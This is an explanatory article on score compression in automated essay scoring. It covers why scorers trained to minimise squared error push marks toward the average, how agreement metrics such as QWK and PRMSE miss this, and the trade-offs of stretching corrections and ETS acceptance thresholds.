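# Score compression in automated essay scoring: how large the bias is, who it affects and how far it can be corrected

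## How essay scorers are built and how their marks are checked

Automated essay scoring uses a computer model to give an essay the mark a human rater would give it. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and testing companies and several US states now rely on it, largely because reading essays by hand takes so long. Many of these models have a fault called score compression, in which their marks spread less than human marks do, so weak essays tend to score too high and strong essays too low. Some of the usual checks barely detect this, for reasons that depend on how the models produce marks and how testers compare them with human marks.

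### One essay's path

*Ohio's Machine-Scoring Process*, published by the Ohio Department of Education and updated in January 2026, describes the procedure for the state's tests. Each new question first appears in a live test as a trial item that doesn't count towards anyone's result. Ohio educators read the trial answers and pick out examples of every score level. Human raters train on those examples and on a rubric, which describes what an answer must do to earn each mark, and then mark all the trial answers. A random sample of 2,500 answers gets a second human mark, and a third rater decides the mark where the first two differ.

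The state's contractor, Cambium, trains its scoring model on 2,000 of these answers and keeps back about 500 to compare machine marks with human marks on answers the model hasn't seen. The model marks new students' work only after this check. To continue checking the model during the test, human raters also mark the first 500 answers that arrive and a quarter of the answers over the whole test window.

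Developers therefore use human marks both to train the model and to judge how well it reproduces them.

### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest kind of essay scorer counts features of the text. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) reports a first trial on 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, each judged by at least four teachers. A program counted 30 properties of every essay, including commas, spelling errors and average word length. Multiple regression then combined the counts, giving each the weight that best predicted the teachers' marks. The combined prediction correlated with those marks at 0.71. Page called the counts "proxes" because they approximate the intrinsic qualities a reader cares about, such as apt choice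 of words, which Page called "trins". The best single prox was variation in word length, which correlated with the marks at 0.53, compared with 0.32 for the number of words. Page then set the weights on one half of the essays and tested them on 138 others. Correlations between pairs of judges, comprising four teachers and the computer, ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and for practical purposes Page could not tell the five apart.

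Counting is still in use, for example in e-rater, an engine from the testing company ETS that works from features of grammar, usage, style, organization and word choice. *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes the newest engine for the writing test of ACT, a US college admissions exam. The engine computes 39 features and feeds them to a boosted regression, which adds up many small decision rules, whereas Page used a single weighted sum. Since October 2022, engines from this family have given one of an essay's two marks, first in ACT's international program and later in its US programs.

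A fine-tuned scorer learns which patterns of wording go with high marks, without being given a list of features. It starts as a neural network, such as Google's BERT, that has already been trained on a huge body of ordinary text, and is then trained further on essays that humans have marked. Mayfield and Black (2020), in *Should You Fine-Tune BERT for Automated Essay Scoring?*, tested this method on five sets of about 1,800 school essays each. BERT agreed with human raters about as well as older methods did, but took roughly 30 to 100 times as long to train, and they knew of no company that used such networks for high-stakes marking. By 2022, every top team in a US national scoring competition used transformers, the type of network to which BERT belongs, according to Cambium Assessment's announcement that it had won. *Sue Lottridge*, the ASU+GSV Summit's speaker profile of the company's chief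 scientist, says that all of its scoring software now uses large language models and that the software handles over 20 million written and spoken responses a year.

ETS has moved the same way with TOEFL, its English test for university applicants. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025), the company's own AI engine, trained on human ratings, scores the writing section under the changes that took effect in January 2026. The document does not say whether the engine uses counted features, a fine-tuned network or both.

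Zero-shot scoring does without the marked essays as well. Someone gives a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, the rubric and an essay and asks for a mark. The prompt in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) contained only an instruction to act as an expert rater, the official rubric, the essay, and a requirement to reply with a whole number from 1 to 6 and a short reason. The method is attractive because it avoids the cost of having, for example, 2,500 answers marked twice. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found 65 studies of marking by generative language models, three of them from 2023 and 31 from the first eight months of 2025. So far zero-shot scoring is mostly used in research, and the exam programs described above all train their engines on human marks.

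### How a fine-tuned scorer arrives at a mark

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, set out a typical procedure. Before training, they rescale every human mark to lie between 0 and 1:

rescaled mark = (mark − lowest mark) / (highest mark − lowest mark)

On a scale from 1 to 6, a human mark of 5 is rescaled to (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. The network reads the essay and its last layer produces a number, which a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.66, the error is 0.14 and the squared error is about 0.02. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average squared error over many essays. Squaring gives large errors more weight, since doubling an error quadruples its square. It also favours predictions that are too close to the average mark, which is where compression in these scorers begins.

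To mark a new essay, the scorer converts the model's output back to the original marking scale and rounds it. For example, an output of 0.66 becomes 1 + 5 × 0.66 = 4.3, which rounds to 4.

The scorer in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) has five outputs, one for each step between neighbouring marks on a six-point scale. It converts these outputs to probabilities, uses them to calculate a value, and rounds that value to a whole mark. ACT's engine produces decimals such as 3.589, which Wood and colleagues convert to whole marks using cut-points (thresholds between one mark and the next) rather than simple rounding. They set the cut-points so that the share of training essays at each mark equals the share that a human rater put there.

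### Reliability, bias and validity

Reliability is the extent to which an essay would get the same mark if it were marked again. For human marking, this is usually tested by having a second rater mark the same essays. Wood and colleagues report that, on the part of the ACT writing test covering ideas and analysis, two human raters gave the same mark to 68% of 5,128 essays and marks within one point of each other to 99%.

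A trained network with fixed settings gives the same text the same score every time. General language models often do not, because they usually choose their words partly at random. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) scored the same student essays three times with each model. One model, DeepSeek V2, produced three sets of total marks with a Kendall's W of 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings.

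Systematic bias is error that goes in the same direction each time an essay is scored. A scorer that marks every essay one point too high, for example, repeats the same error on every run, so rescoring the essays will not reveal it and averaging several runs will not remove it. Compression is a systematic bias that raises the scores of essays at the bottom of the scale and lowers the scores of those at the top.

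A mark is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Marks can be repeatable and correct on average and still be a poor measure of writing. Page admitted that the early programs largely ignored the order of an essay's contents. Shuffling the sentences would leave nearly all the counts the same, so the mark would hardly change, though no teacher would accept the shuffled essay.

### Measuring agreement

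Exact agreement is the share of essays on which machine and human give the same mark. Adjacent agreement, as used here, is the share on which they differ by at most one point, exact matches included. (Wood and colleagues report the exact matches separately, so their "adjacent" figures look much lower.)

The offset is the average machine mark minus the average human mark. Half a point means more on a short scale than on a long one, so testers often divide the offset by the spread of the marks to get the standardised mean difference (SMD). RSMTool, a program that evaluates scoring engines, divides by the standard deviation of the human marks, according to its documentation, *Evaluation Metrics*. Wood and colleagues instead use the pooled spread of the human and machine marks. The slope is how many points the machine mark rises, on average, for each point the human mark rises. A slope of 1 means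 no compression, and a slope of 0 means the machine marks do not follow the human marks at all.

Take ten invented essays and two invented scorers.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Scorer A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Scorer B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

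Scorer A compresses. Scorer B adds a point to everything and stops at 6.

The measure that researchers quote most is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It compares the disagreement between two sets of marks with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here K is the number of marks on the scale, Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays with human mark i and machine mark j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine's marks were assigned to the essays at random. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between the two marks. The statistic is 1 when all the marks match and 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance.

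Scorer A is one point off the human mark on six of the ten essays and matches it on the rest, so its squared gaps add up to 6. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the ten human marks with each of A's ten marks. The squared gap averages 2.9 over those hundred pairs, which makes 29 for ten essays. The divisor (K − 1)² appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and QWK is 1 − 6/29, or 0.79. Scorer B is one point off on nine essays and has a chance figure of 49, so its QWK is 1 − 9/49, or 0.82.

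| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 40% | 10% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Offset | 0 | +0.9 |
| SMD | 0 | 0.57 |
| Slope | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| QWK | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Scorers A and B have similar QWK values, but their faults have almost nothing in common. Subtracting one point from each of B's marks would make nine of the ten right, while adding or subtracting a constant would not improve A's. Rangel and Davalos object to studies that report only QWK for this reason, since the pattern of the errors determines whether a simple correction exists. Correlation is no better at detecting these faults. It is 0.95 for A and 0.98 for B, because both put the essays in nearly the right order. Of the measures in the table, only the slope directly shows A's fault.

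Li and colleagues found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97 across the studies they gathered. Part of that range reflects differences in models, essays and raters. Two scorers with the same QWK may still behave differently.

Adjacent agreement has a weakness of its own, which appears as soon as most essays sit in the middle of the scale, as they usually do. Rangel and Davalos drew 1,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 10 from a public collection called ASAP 2.0. Human raters had marked them like this:

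| Human mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 79 | 267 | 372 | 210 | 62 | 10 |

A marker who gave every essay a 3 without reading it would be exactly right on 372 essays and within a point on 849 (267 + 372 + 210), an adjacent agreement of 85%. The average human mark is 2.94, so the SMD would be a negligible 0.06. Only the slope and QWK, both exactly 0, would show that the marker had not distinguished between stronger and weaker essays. The 18 openly available language models in the same study had adjacent agreement of between 82% and 95%, so the lowest of them did worse on this measure than a marker who gave every essay a 3.

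### Compression on a six-point scale

Those 18 models gave an average mark of 2.15 to essays that human raters had marked 1, and 4.00 to essays that raters had marked 6. They marked weak essays too high and strong essays too low, and these errors can cancel out in the average. One of the models, Kimi-K2.6, compressed its marks like the rest but had an offset of −0.01, so a check on the average alone would not have detected the compression. The errors also have less effect on overall results because they are largest at the ends of the scale, where there are few essays. Only 10 of the thousand essays had earned a 6.

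Another test used longer-established marks and coarser bands. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), an openly available model put 60.1% of 12,100 TOEFL essays in the middle of three bands, compared with 54.3% for ETS. This is a milder case of compression, and the model's QWK was 0.70.

An engine's final marks need not be compressed. Because of its cut-points, ACT's engine gave 3.3% of new essays a 1 for ideas and analysis, compared with 3.6% for the first human rater, and both gave 1.3% a 6. Even when these shares match, whether the right essays receive the 6s depends on how well the engine ranks the essays. The engine's marks correlated with the human rater's at 0.85.

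One should not expect a slope of exactly 1, because the slope equals the correlation between the two sets of marks multiplied by the ratio of their spreads (machine over human). The marks of ACT's two human raters had equal spreads and a correlation of 0.83, so the slope from one rater to the other is also 0.83. The engine's slope is about the same. A machine with that slope compresses marks no more than a second human rater would. Scorer A's slope, 0.51, is well below that.

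## Why the prediction with the smallest error is too close to the average

A scorer that minimises squared error will compress its marks even if its training goes perfectly. An essay's text never fully determines the mark a human rater will give it, and when the mark is uncertain, the prediction with the smallest expected error is usually closer to the average mark than the rater's mark is.

Suppose a scorer cannot tell four essays apart because they are about equally long and use similar words and arguments. Human raters gave them 4, 5, 5 and 6, but the scorer has to give all four the same number. If it gives 5, the squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. If it gives 6, they are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 6. The smallest possible total comes from giving 5, the average of the four marks, so the essay that earned a 6 gets a 5.

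If a model can't distinguish an essay that earned a 6 from one that earned a 4, it predicts a 5 for both, and the two errors cancel. Across all the 6s, however, the predictions are too low, because 6 is the top score and any group that mixes 6s with other essays averages less than 6. Predictions for the 1s are too high for the same reason, since no essay scores below 1. Essays that earned a 5 may resemble either 6s or 4s, but 4s are far more common, so the similar essays they are grouped with usually bring the average below 5.

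The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average human mark of all the essays that look the same to the automated scorer. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) starts from this standard result to describe what essay scorers learn.

### How far the marks shrink

Write H for the human mark and M for the scorer's output, and suppose M is the expected human mark. The remaining error, H − M, must then be uncorrelated with M. If high outputs were usually too low, for example, raising them would reduce the error, and M would not have been the best prediction. It follows that the covariance of the two marks (the average product of their distances from their own means) equals the variance of M:

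Cov(M, H) = Var(M)

The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations (SD), so

r = Cov(M, H) / (SD(M) × SD(H)) = SD(M) / SD(H)

The machine's spread is therefore r times the human spread. The slope is the correlation multiplied by this ratio of spreads, so it equals r². *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) derives the same slope for ordinary linear regression.

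In this example, human marks have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and a scorer's outputs correlate with them at 0.8. The scorer has the smallest mean squared error possible with the information it uses from the text. If we ignore rounding and assume that the average output rises in a straight line with the human mark, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a slope of 0.64. Essays that humans marked 6 therefore get an average output of 3 + 0.64 × 3 = 4.92, and essays that humans marked 1 get an average of 3 − 0.64 × 2 = 1.72. The offset is zero, and the mean squared error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

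Marks from a real test fit the rule closely. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) examines an ETS test for schoolchildren learning English. One question asked them to describe a picture, for a mark from 0 to 2. The published figures imply that the engine's unrounded marks had a correlation of about 0.90 with a human rater's. The human marks had a standard deviation of 0.63, so the rule predicts a standard deviation of 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57 for the engine's marks, which matches the actual figure.

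### What stretching does to the error

One remedy is to stretch the outputs away from the mean of 3. Multiplying each output's distance from the mean by 1/r, or 1.25, gives the machine scores the same spread as the human scores. Multiplying by 1/r², or about 1.56, brings the slope to 1.

The effect on QWK is easier to see after rewriting its formula. The average squared gap between the two marks on the same essay is

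Var(H) + Var(M) − 2 Cov(M, H) + (mean of M − mean of H)²

In the chance figure, which pairs the marks at random, the covariance drops out and the other terms stay the same. Dividing the first average by the second and subtracting the result from 1 gives

QWK = 2 Cov(M, H) / [Var(H) + Var(M) + (mean of M − mean of H)²]

RSMTool uses this formula for unrounded marks and credits its derivation to *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction Accuracy* (Haberman, 2019). The formula also works for whole marks. The invented Scorer A's marks had a covariance of 1.15 with the human marks, and the two variances were 2.25 and 0.65, so its QWK is 2.30/2.90, or 0.79 as before.

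| | Uncorrected | Stretched to the human spread | Stretched to slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD of machine marks | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Slope | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average for essays humans marked 6 | 4.92 | 5.40 | 6.00 |
| Average for essays humans marked 1 | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared error | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| QWK | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

QWK is highest when the machine and human marks have the same spread. For any correlation r, it equals 2r²/(1 + r²) for both the uncorrected marks and the marks with slope 1.

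Matching the human spread is common. RSMTool converts each output to a number of standard deviations from the machine's mean, then converts that number back using the human mean and standard deviation, with both means and standard deviations measured on the training essays. On the picture question, matching the human mean and spread raised QWK from 0.896 to 0.900. *Impact of Categorization and Scaling on Classification Agreement and Prediction Accuracy Statistics* (Wang and Dorans, 2021) found the same trade-off in the general case of marks that follow a bell curve, with agreement rising and prediction accuracy falling.

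The loss of accuracy depends on the correlation, r. Matching the spread raises the mean squared error above its minimum by (1 − r)² times the human variance. This increase is 0.04 in the example, and it would be 0.01 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5. Stretching to slope 1 adds much more error for a weak scorer. At a correlation of 0.5, the mean squared error would reach 3, three times the error from giving every essay the average mark. Any scorer with a correlation below about 0.71 does worse than that constant mark once its slope is 1.

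Other fields that use regression face the same trade-off. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) examines models that estimate people's ages from brain scans, which tend to underestimate the ages of older people and overestimate those of younger people. Its corrections remove this bias towards the mean but generally raise the mean squared error.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

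The uncorrected scorer's output is by construction the expected human mark, so the essays it scores at 4.92 have human marks that vary but average 4.92. In this sense the scorer is unbiased at every point of its scale. The bias appears when essays are grouped by human mark instead of machine mark. Essays that humans marked 6 also receive an average of 4.92 from the scorer, which is more than a point too low.

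Researchers disagree about whether to call the second pattern a bias. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) reports a neural network that underestimated the largest values and overestimated the smallest. It denies that this is a bias, because each prediction was right on average, and attributes the pattern to regression towards the mean, which occurs whenever two quantities correlate imperfectly. Lee and Chen call the same pattern a systematic bias given the true outcome. Both usages are defensible for essay marks, but they lead to different corrections.

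Stretching the scores reduces one kind of bias only by increasing the other. Matching their spread to that of the human marks raises a score of 4.92 to 5.4, although the human marks for those essays still average 4.92. Setting the slope to 1 raises it to 6, so a teacher who sees a machine mark of 6 would have an essay that human raters would, on average, mark just under 5.

### Who gains and who loses

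Stretching helps students whose essays are far from the average and hurts those in the middle. The squared error for a given human mark has two parts, the square of the average shortfall and the variation of the outputs around their average. Stretching shrinks the shortfall but magnifies the variation. If both sets of marks follow a bell curve, the example gives these mean squared errors:

| Human mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
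|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.40 |
| Stretched to the human spread | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Stretched to slope 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Matching the spread makes marks less accurate for the 77% of essays within about 1.2 points of the mean and more accurate for the other 23%. One could reasonably accept this trade-off, since the errors it removes are the largest ones and always affect the same kinds of student. But the average error does not show which students' marks became less accurate.

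Stretching the scores doesn't change the order of the essays, so it matters most when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. If students need 4.5 for a place on an advanced course, human raters would admit 6.7% of them and the uncorrected scorer only 3.0%. Stretching the machine's scores to match the spread of the human scores raises its figure to 6.7% by admitting students whose original outputs were between 4.2 and 4.5. Human raters would have given 4.5 or more to between 31% and 50% of those students, depending on the original output. The correction therefore admits some strong writers who would have missed out, but most of the added students would not have qualified under a human rater. At the bottom of the scale, the same stretch would select more students for extra help, including some who don't need it.

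Compression also distorts comparisons between groups. Lee and Chen show that when a study uses predictions in place of real outcomes, the effects it estimates are multiplied by the slope, provided that whatever is being studied affects the prediction only through the real outcome. If tutoring raised human marks by half a point, the gain measured with the uncorrected scorer would be 0.32. With a scorer whose slope is 1, it would be the full half point, despite larger errors on individual essays. The best amount of stretch therefore depends on how the marks will be used.

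### Human raters regress too

So far the example has treated the human mark as the right answer, but a second rater's marks also fall back towards the mean, as happened with ACT's raters. If two raters' marks have the same mean of 3 and the same spread, and correlate at 0.75, the essays that the first rater marked 6 will average 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 from the second. This happens though the second rater is no more cautious than the first, because some of the 6s came from a generous reading that the second rater is unlikely to repeat.

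Test theory handles this by splitting each human mark into a true score and a random error. The true score is the average mark an essay would get from a very large number of raters. Reliability is the share of the variance in marks that comes from true scores, and for two interchangeable raters it equals the correlation between them. Of the human variance of 1 in the example, 0.75 is variation in true scores and 0.25 is rater error. Kelley's formula, named after the American psychologist Truman Kelley, then gives the best estimate of the true score behind a single mark:

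expected true score = reliability × mark + (1 − reliability) × average mark

Essays that the first rater marked 6 have an average true score of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.25, the same as the second rater's average. A scorer that gave every essay its true score would therefore also average 5.25 on these essays, and would have a slope of 0.75 on the first rater's marks. The uncorrected scorer averages 4.92, which is 1.08 points below the first rater's 6, but only 0.33 of that gap comes from the scorer.

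The uncorrected scorer's slope against true scores is 0.64/0.75, or 0.85. Stretching its outputs by a factor of 1.17 would bring that slope to 1, and essays marked 6 would then average 5.25, as they do with a second human. Stretching the outputs until the slope against observed marks is 1 would overcorrect, because the slope against true scores would then be 1.33 and essays with a true score of 5 would average 5.67 from the machine.

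Rater error also explains how a machine can agree with a human rater more closely than another human does. The scorer in the example correlates with a rater at 0.8, while two raters correlate at 0.75. Uto found a similar gap on one set of school essays, where a BERT scorer had a QWK of 0.80 with the sum of two raters' marks and the raters had a QWK of 0.72 with each other. The sum is easier to predict than one rater's marks because some of the raters' errors cancel.

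Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend judging a machine against estimated true scores for this reason. PRMSE stands for proportional reduction in mean squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

Nobody can observe a true score, but essays with two human marks are enough to estimate the variance of true scores and the model's squared error against them. Half the average squared difference between the two raters' marks estimates the variance of rater error, which is then subtracted from the variance of a single rater's marks and from the model's squared error against that rater. In the example, the squared error against a single rater is 0.36, and 0.25 of that is rater error. That leaves 0.11, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.11/0.75, or about 0.85.

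To test PRMSE, Loukina and colleagues simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores and groups of raters who ranged from careless (their marks correlated at 0.40 with each other) to careful (0.80). They then compared one simulated scorer with raters from each group. R², which is calculated like PRMSE but from the observed marks, ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 even though the scorer never changed. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. Loukina and colleagues advise having at least 1,000 essays marked twice, or perhaps 500 if the raters' marks correlate above 0.65.

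PRMSE assumes that rater errors are random. If every rater is too generous to long essays, that generosity counts as part of the "true" score, and a machine that reproduces it gets no lower a PRMSE. PRMSE is also poor at detecting compression, because it is higher when errors are smaller. In the example, it is highest for the uncorrected marks, at 0.85, and falls to 0.80 when the spreads match and 0.58 when the slope is 1. On the ETS picture question, where the machine was far more accurate, matching the human mean and spread lowered PRMSE only from 0.986 to 0.980.

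### Other causes in trained scorers

Developers often blame compression on having too few very good and very bad essays to train on. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* used a dataset with 9,021 essays marked 3 and only 200 marked 6. To keep predictions from being pulled towards the common marks, the study weighted errors by the rarity of the mark, so an error on a 6 counted about 45 times as much as an error on a 3. This weighting trains the scorer as though all marks were equally common, so an essay that could be a 5 or a 6 gets a higher prediction than the real frequencies justify. Weighting is therefore another way to reduce error at the ends of the scale by accepting more in the middle.

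A shortage of examples does seem to matter. *Mitigating Data Imbalance in Automated Speaking Assessment* (2025) reports that a BERT-based scorer of spoken English was 54.8% accurate overall but 48.1% accurate when every level counted equally, even though it was trained with a loss function meant to counter the imbalance. The scorer did worse on rare levels, but this result does not show that their rarity was the reason. According to *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026), standard training on unbalanced data typically gives low error where examples are plentiful and rising error towards the extremes. But under the expected-mark argument, error should rise towards the extremes however many essays there are.

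An experiment from astronomy distinguishes between the two explanations. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a neural network on 1,000 examples spread evenly over the whole range, so extreme values were as common as values near the middle. The correct output was always twice the input, but Ting added random noise to the inputs. When the noise was as large as the spread of the inputs, the slope of the predictions on the true values fell to about 0.5. When it was a third as large, the slope was about 0.9. A simple linear regression showed the same effect. Ting argues that neither more data nor a more complex model removes it. The features of an essay are a similarly noisy guide to its quality, so collecting more essays scored 6 should help a model identify them but will not bring its slope to 1.

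The output layer may add a little compression of its own, because a sigmoid function approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. Choi and colleagues, who use a linear correction to deal with this, say that fine-tuned scorers tend to predict 0.95 to 0.99 for essays whose rescaled mark is 1. They attribute this to bias from the training data and offer it as an illustration rather than a measured result. A prediction of 0.95 converts to 5.75 on a scale from 1 to 6, which still rounds to 6, but on a scale from 0 to 60 it converts to 57 instead of 60.

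In the worked example, only outputs of 5.5 or more round to a 6. Under a bell curve, 0.09% of the uncorrected outputs reach 5.5, compared with 0.6% of the human marks, so even modest compression can make the top mark almost disappear. But rounding usually widens the overall spread slightly, because it moves outputs apart as often as together and adds variation of its own. On the ETS picture question, it raised the engine's standard deviation from 0.57 to 0.62, close to the human figure of 0.63, so a check on rounded marks alone would have found hardly any compression.

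Averaging several models' scores narrows the spread wherever the models disagree, but the slope of the averaged scores is simply the average of the models' slopes. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found slopes of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 for three language models marking university work, and 0.27 for their combined marks. Averaging can still improve the ranking of essays by cancelling the models' separate errors.

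### Why zero-shot models are different

Much of this does not apply to zero-shot scorers. Nobody has fitted them to the human marks by minimising squared error, so their spread need not equal r times the human spread. They have no set of training essays in which 6s are scarce, and they write their mark as text instead of passing it through a sigmoid. Whole-number marks and averaging still affect them. When Rangel and Davalos took the median mark of their three best models, QWK was 0.594, slightly below the 0.604 of the best model alone. With the median of 17 models, it was 0.535.

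These models still compress scores. In that study, the median model's spread was 0.62 of the human spread, and 97% of all machine marks were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human marks. The median rank correlation with human marks was 0.53. If the ordinary correlation was similar, the error would have been smallest with a spread of about 0.53 of the human spread, slightly narrower than the typical model's. The typical model's main weakness would then be that it ranks essays poorly, and stretching its marks to the human spread would increase its average error.

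One plausible cause is that a rubric alone does not specify how good an essay must be to earn a 6. *MADRAG* (2026) tested this with a system in which several language-model agents look up similar essays that humans have already marked, then debate the new essay's mark. On essays that at least one rater had given the lowest or highest possible mark, the system missed that mark by about 1.0 point on average, while versions without the marked examples missed it by more than 1.5. Using several agents without examples helped little, and on one of the two essay sets it made the marks worse. The examples therefore seem to account for most of the gain. The remaining error of 1.0 overstates the compression, because an extreme mark from one rater was enough to include an essay, and a second human rater would also have given many of these essays a less extreme mark.

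## ETS and e-rater: the rules for accepting a machine's marks

Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used e-rater since 1999 and found early on that it compressed scores. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects ETS's studies of e-rater for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. In one study, published in 2000, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote two essays each. The version of e-rater then in use gave fewer very high and very low marks than human raters did. Its marks correlated at 0.24 with marks for samples of the students' coursework, compared with 0.31 for a single human rater's marks. A narrower spread does not lower a correlation by itself, because correlation does not depend on scale, so this version must also have been worse at telling strong essays from weak ones.

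### Scaling e-rater to the human spread

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the next major version, which has ten features covering grammar, usage, mechanics, style, organization, development and vocabulary. The engine expresses each feature in standard deviations from its mean and takes a weighted average. It then sets the spread of the scores directly by rescaling them, as RSMTool does, to the mean and standard deviation of one human rater's marks on the training essays.

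This is an early post-hoc correction, since it changes the scale of the output but not the feature weights. Stretching the machine's scores to match the spread of human scores in the same way raised QWK from 0.78 to 0.80 in the worked example. ETS estimated the stretch from the training essays instead of a separate calibration set. That is fairly safe with ten features, but if a neural network had partly memorised its training essays, its scores would be more spread out on those essays than on new ones, and the stretch would be too small for the new essays.

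Attali and Burstein point out that the uncorrected marks from regression, which have a narrower spread, generally agree better with human marks. They still matched e-rater's spread to that of human marks because e-rater often served as a second rater beside a human, as it did on the GMAT, a business school admissions exam. When a testing program averages two raters' marks, the rater whose marks have the narrower spread has less influence on how the essays rank.

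Wendler and Bridgeman report a trial from late 2009 that shows the effect. GRE test takers at the time wrote an "issue" essay, which defends a view, and an "argument" essay, which criticises someone else's reasoning. On 17,356 essays, the scaled e-rater marks had the same standard deviation as the human marks, 0.93 for issue essays and 0.90 for argument essays. The slope therefore equals the correlation, which was 0.82 for issue essays and 0.74 for argument essays. Two human raters' marks correlated at 0.77 for issue essays and 0.74 for argument essays, so e-rater compressed the marks no more than a second human rater would have.

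Some shrinkage remained in the differences between question types. Human raters gave one type of argument question an average of 3.10, compared with 2.95 for all argument essays, while e-rater averaged 2.95 on both. This may not have been a fault in e-rater, because the trial assigned questions at random. The writers who got that type were probably no better than the others, so either the questions were easier or the raters marked them more generously.

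### The acceptance rules and their reasons

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer, sets out guidelines for using an engine to complement human scoring on high-stakes tests. Casabianca and colleagues say testing programs have widely adopted the framework's limits. ETS's evaluation of e-rater for the GRE, which Williamson co-wrote, applies the same limits and gives reasons for most of them.

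An engine's marks should have a QWK and a correlation of at least 0.70 with human marks. Casabianca and colleagues explain this threshold by squaring the correlation, which gives 0.49. The model therefore accounts for about half of the variance in marks, and error accounts for the rest.

Agreement between machine and human may be at most 0.10 lower than agreement between two humans. If two raters agree at 0.85, for example, the engine needs at least 0.75. Without this rule, an engine could reach 0.70 and still be much worse than a second rater.

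The SMD should be no more than 0.15 in either direction, so that the machine's average mark stays close to the human average. The GRE evaluation lowers this limit to 0.10 for groups of test takers, such as those of one gender, ethnicity or country. The stricter limit is meant to find systematic differences between groups, which can cancel out in the overall average.

The evaluation also includes checks that have no numerical limit. Analysts examine whether e-rater's features fit what the test is meant to measure, and whether its marks relate to outside measures, such as college grades, the way human marks do. They also simulate how reported scores would change if e-rater replaced one of the human raters.

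### How a compressed scorer passes

The uncorrected scorer from the worked example, whose outputs correlate with human marks at 0.8, meets all the overall limits:

| Measure | Limit | Example scorer |
|---|---|---|
| QWK | at least 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | at least 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Loss relative to human–human agreement | at most 0.10 | none (two raters agree at 0.75) |
| SMD, all essays | at most 0.15 | 0 |

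Yet this scorer gives an average of 4.92 to essays that humans marked 6. If an evaluation treated those essays as a group, their SMD would be −1.08, more than ten times the group limit. The limit doesn't apply to them because the rules group essays by who wrote them, not by quality.

Worse scorers would also pass the QWK threshold of 0.70. A scorer with zero offset and the smallest possible squared error would reach it with a slope of 0.54, and would give essays that humans marked 6 an average of 4.6. A scorer that ranked every essay perfectly could pass with a slope of only 0.41, even though linear rescaling would correct all its marks.

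The group limit gives some indirect protection against compression. Suppose the example scorer's average output for a given human mark is the same for every group. A group whose human average is 0.28 standard deviations below the overall mean would then get machine marks about 0.10 standard deviations too high, which is enough to reach the limit. But if all the groups have similar human averages, this check won't detect the compression.

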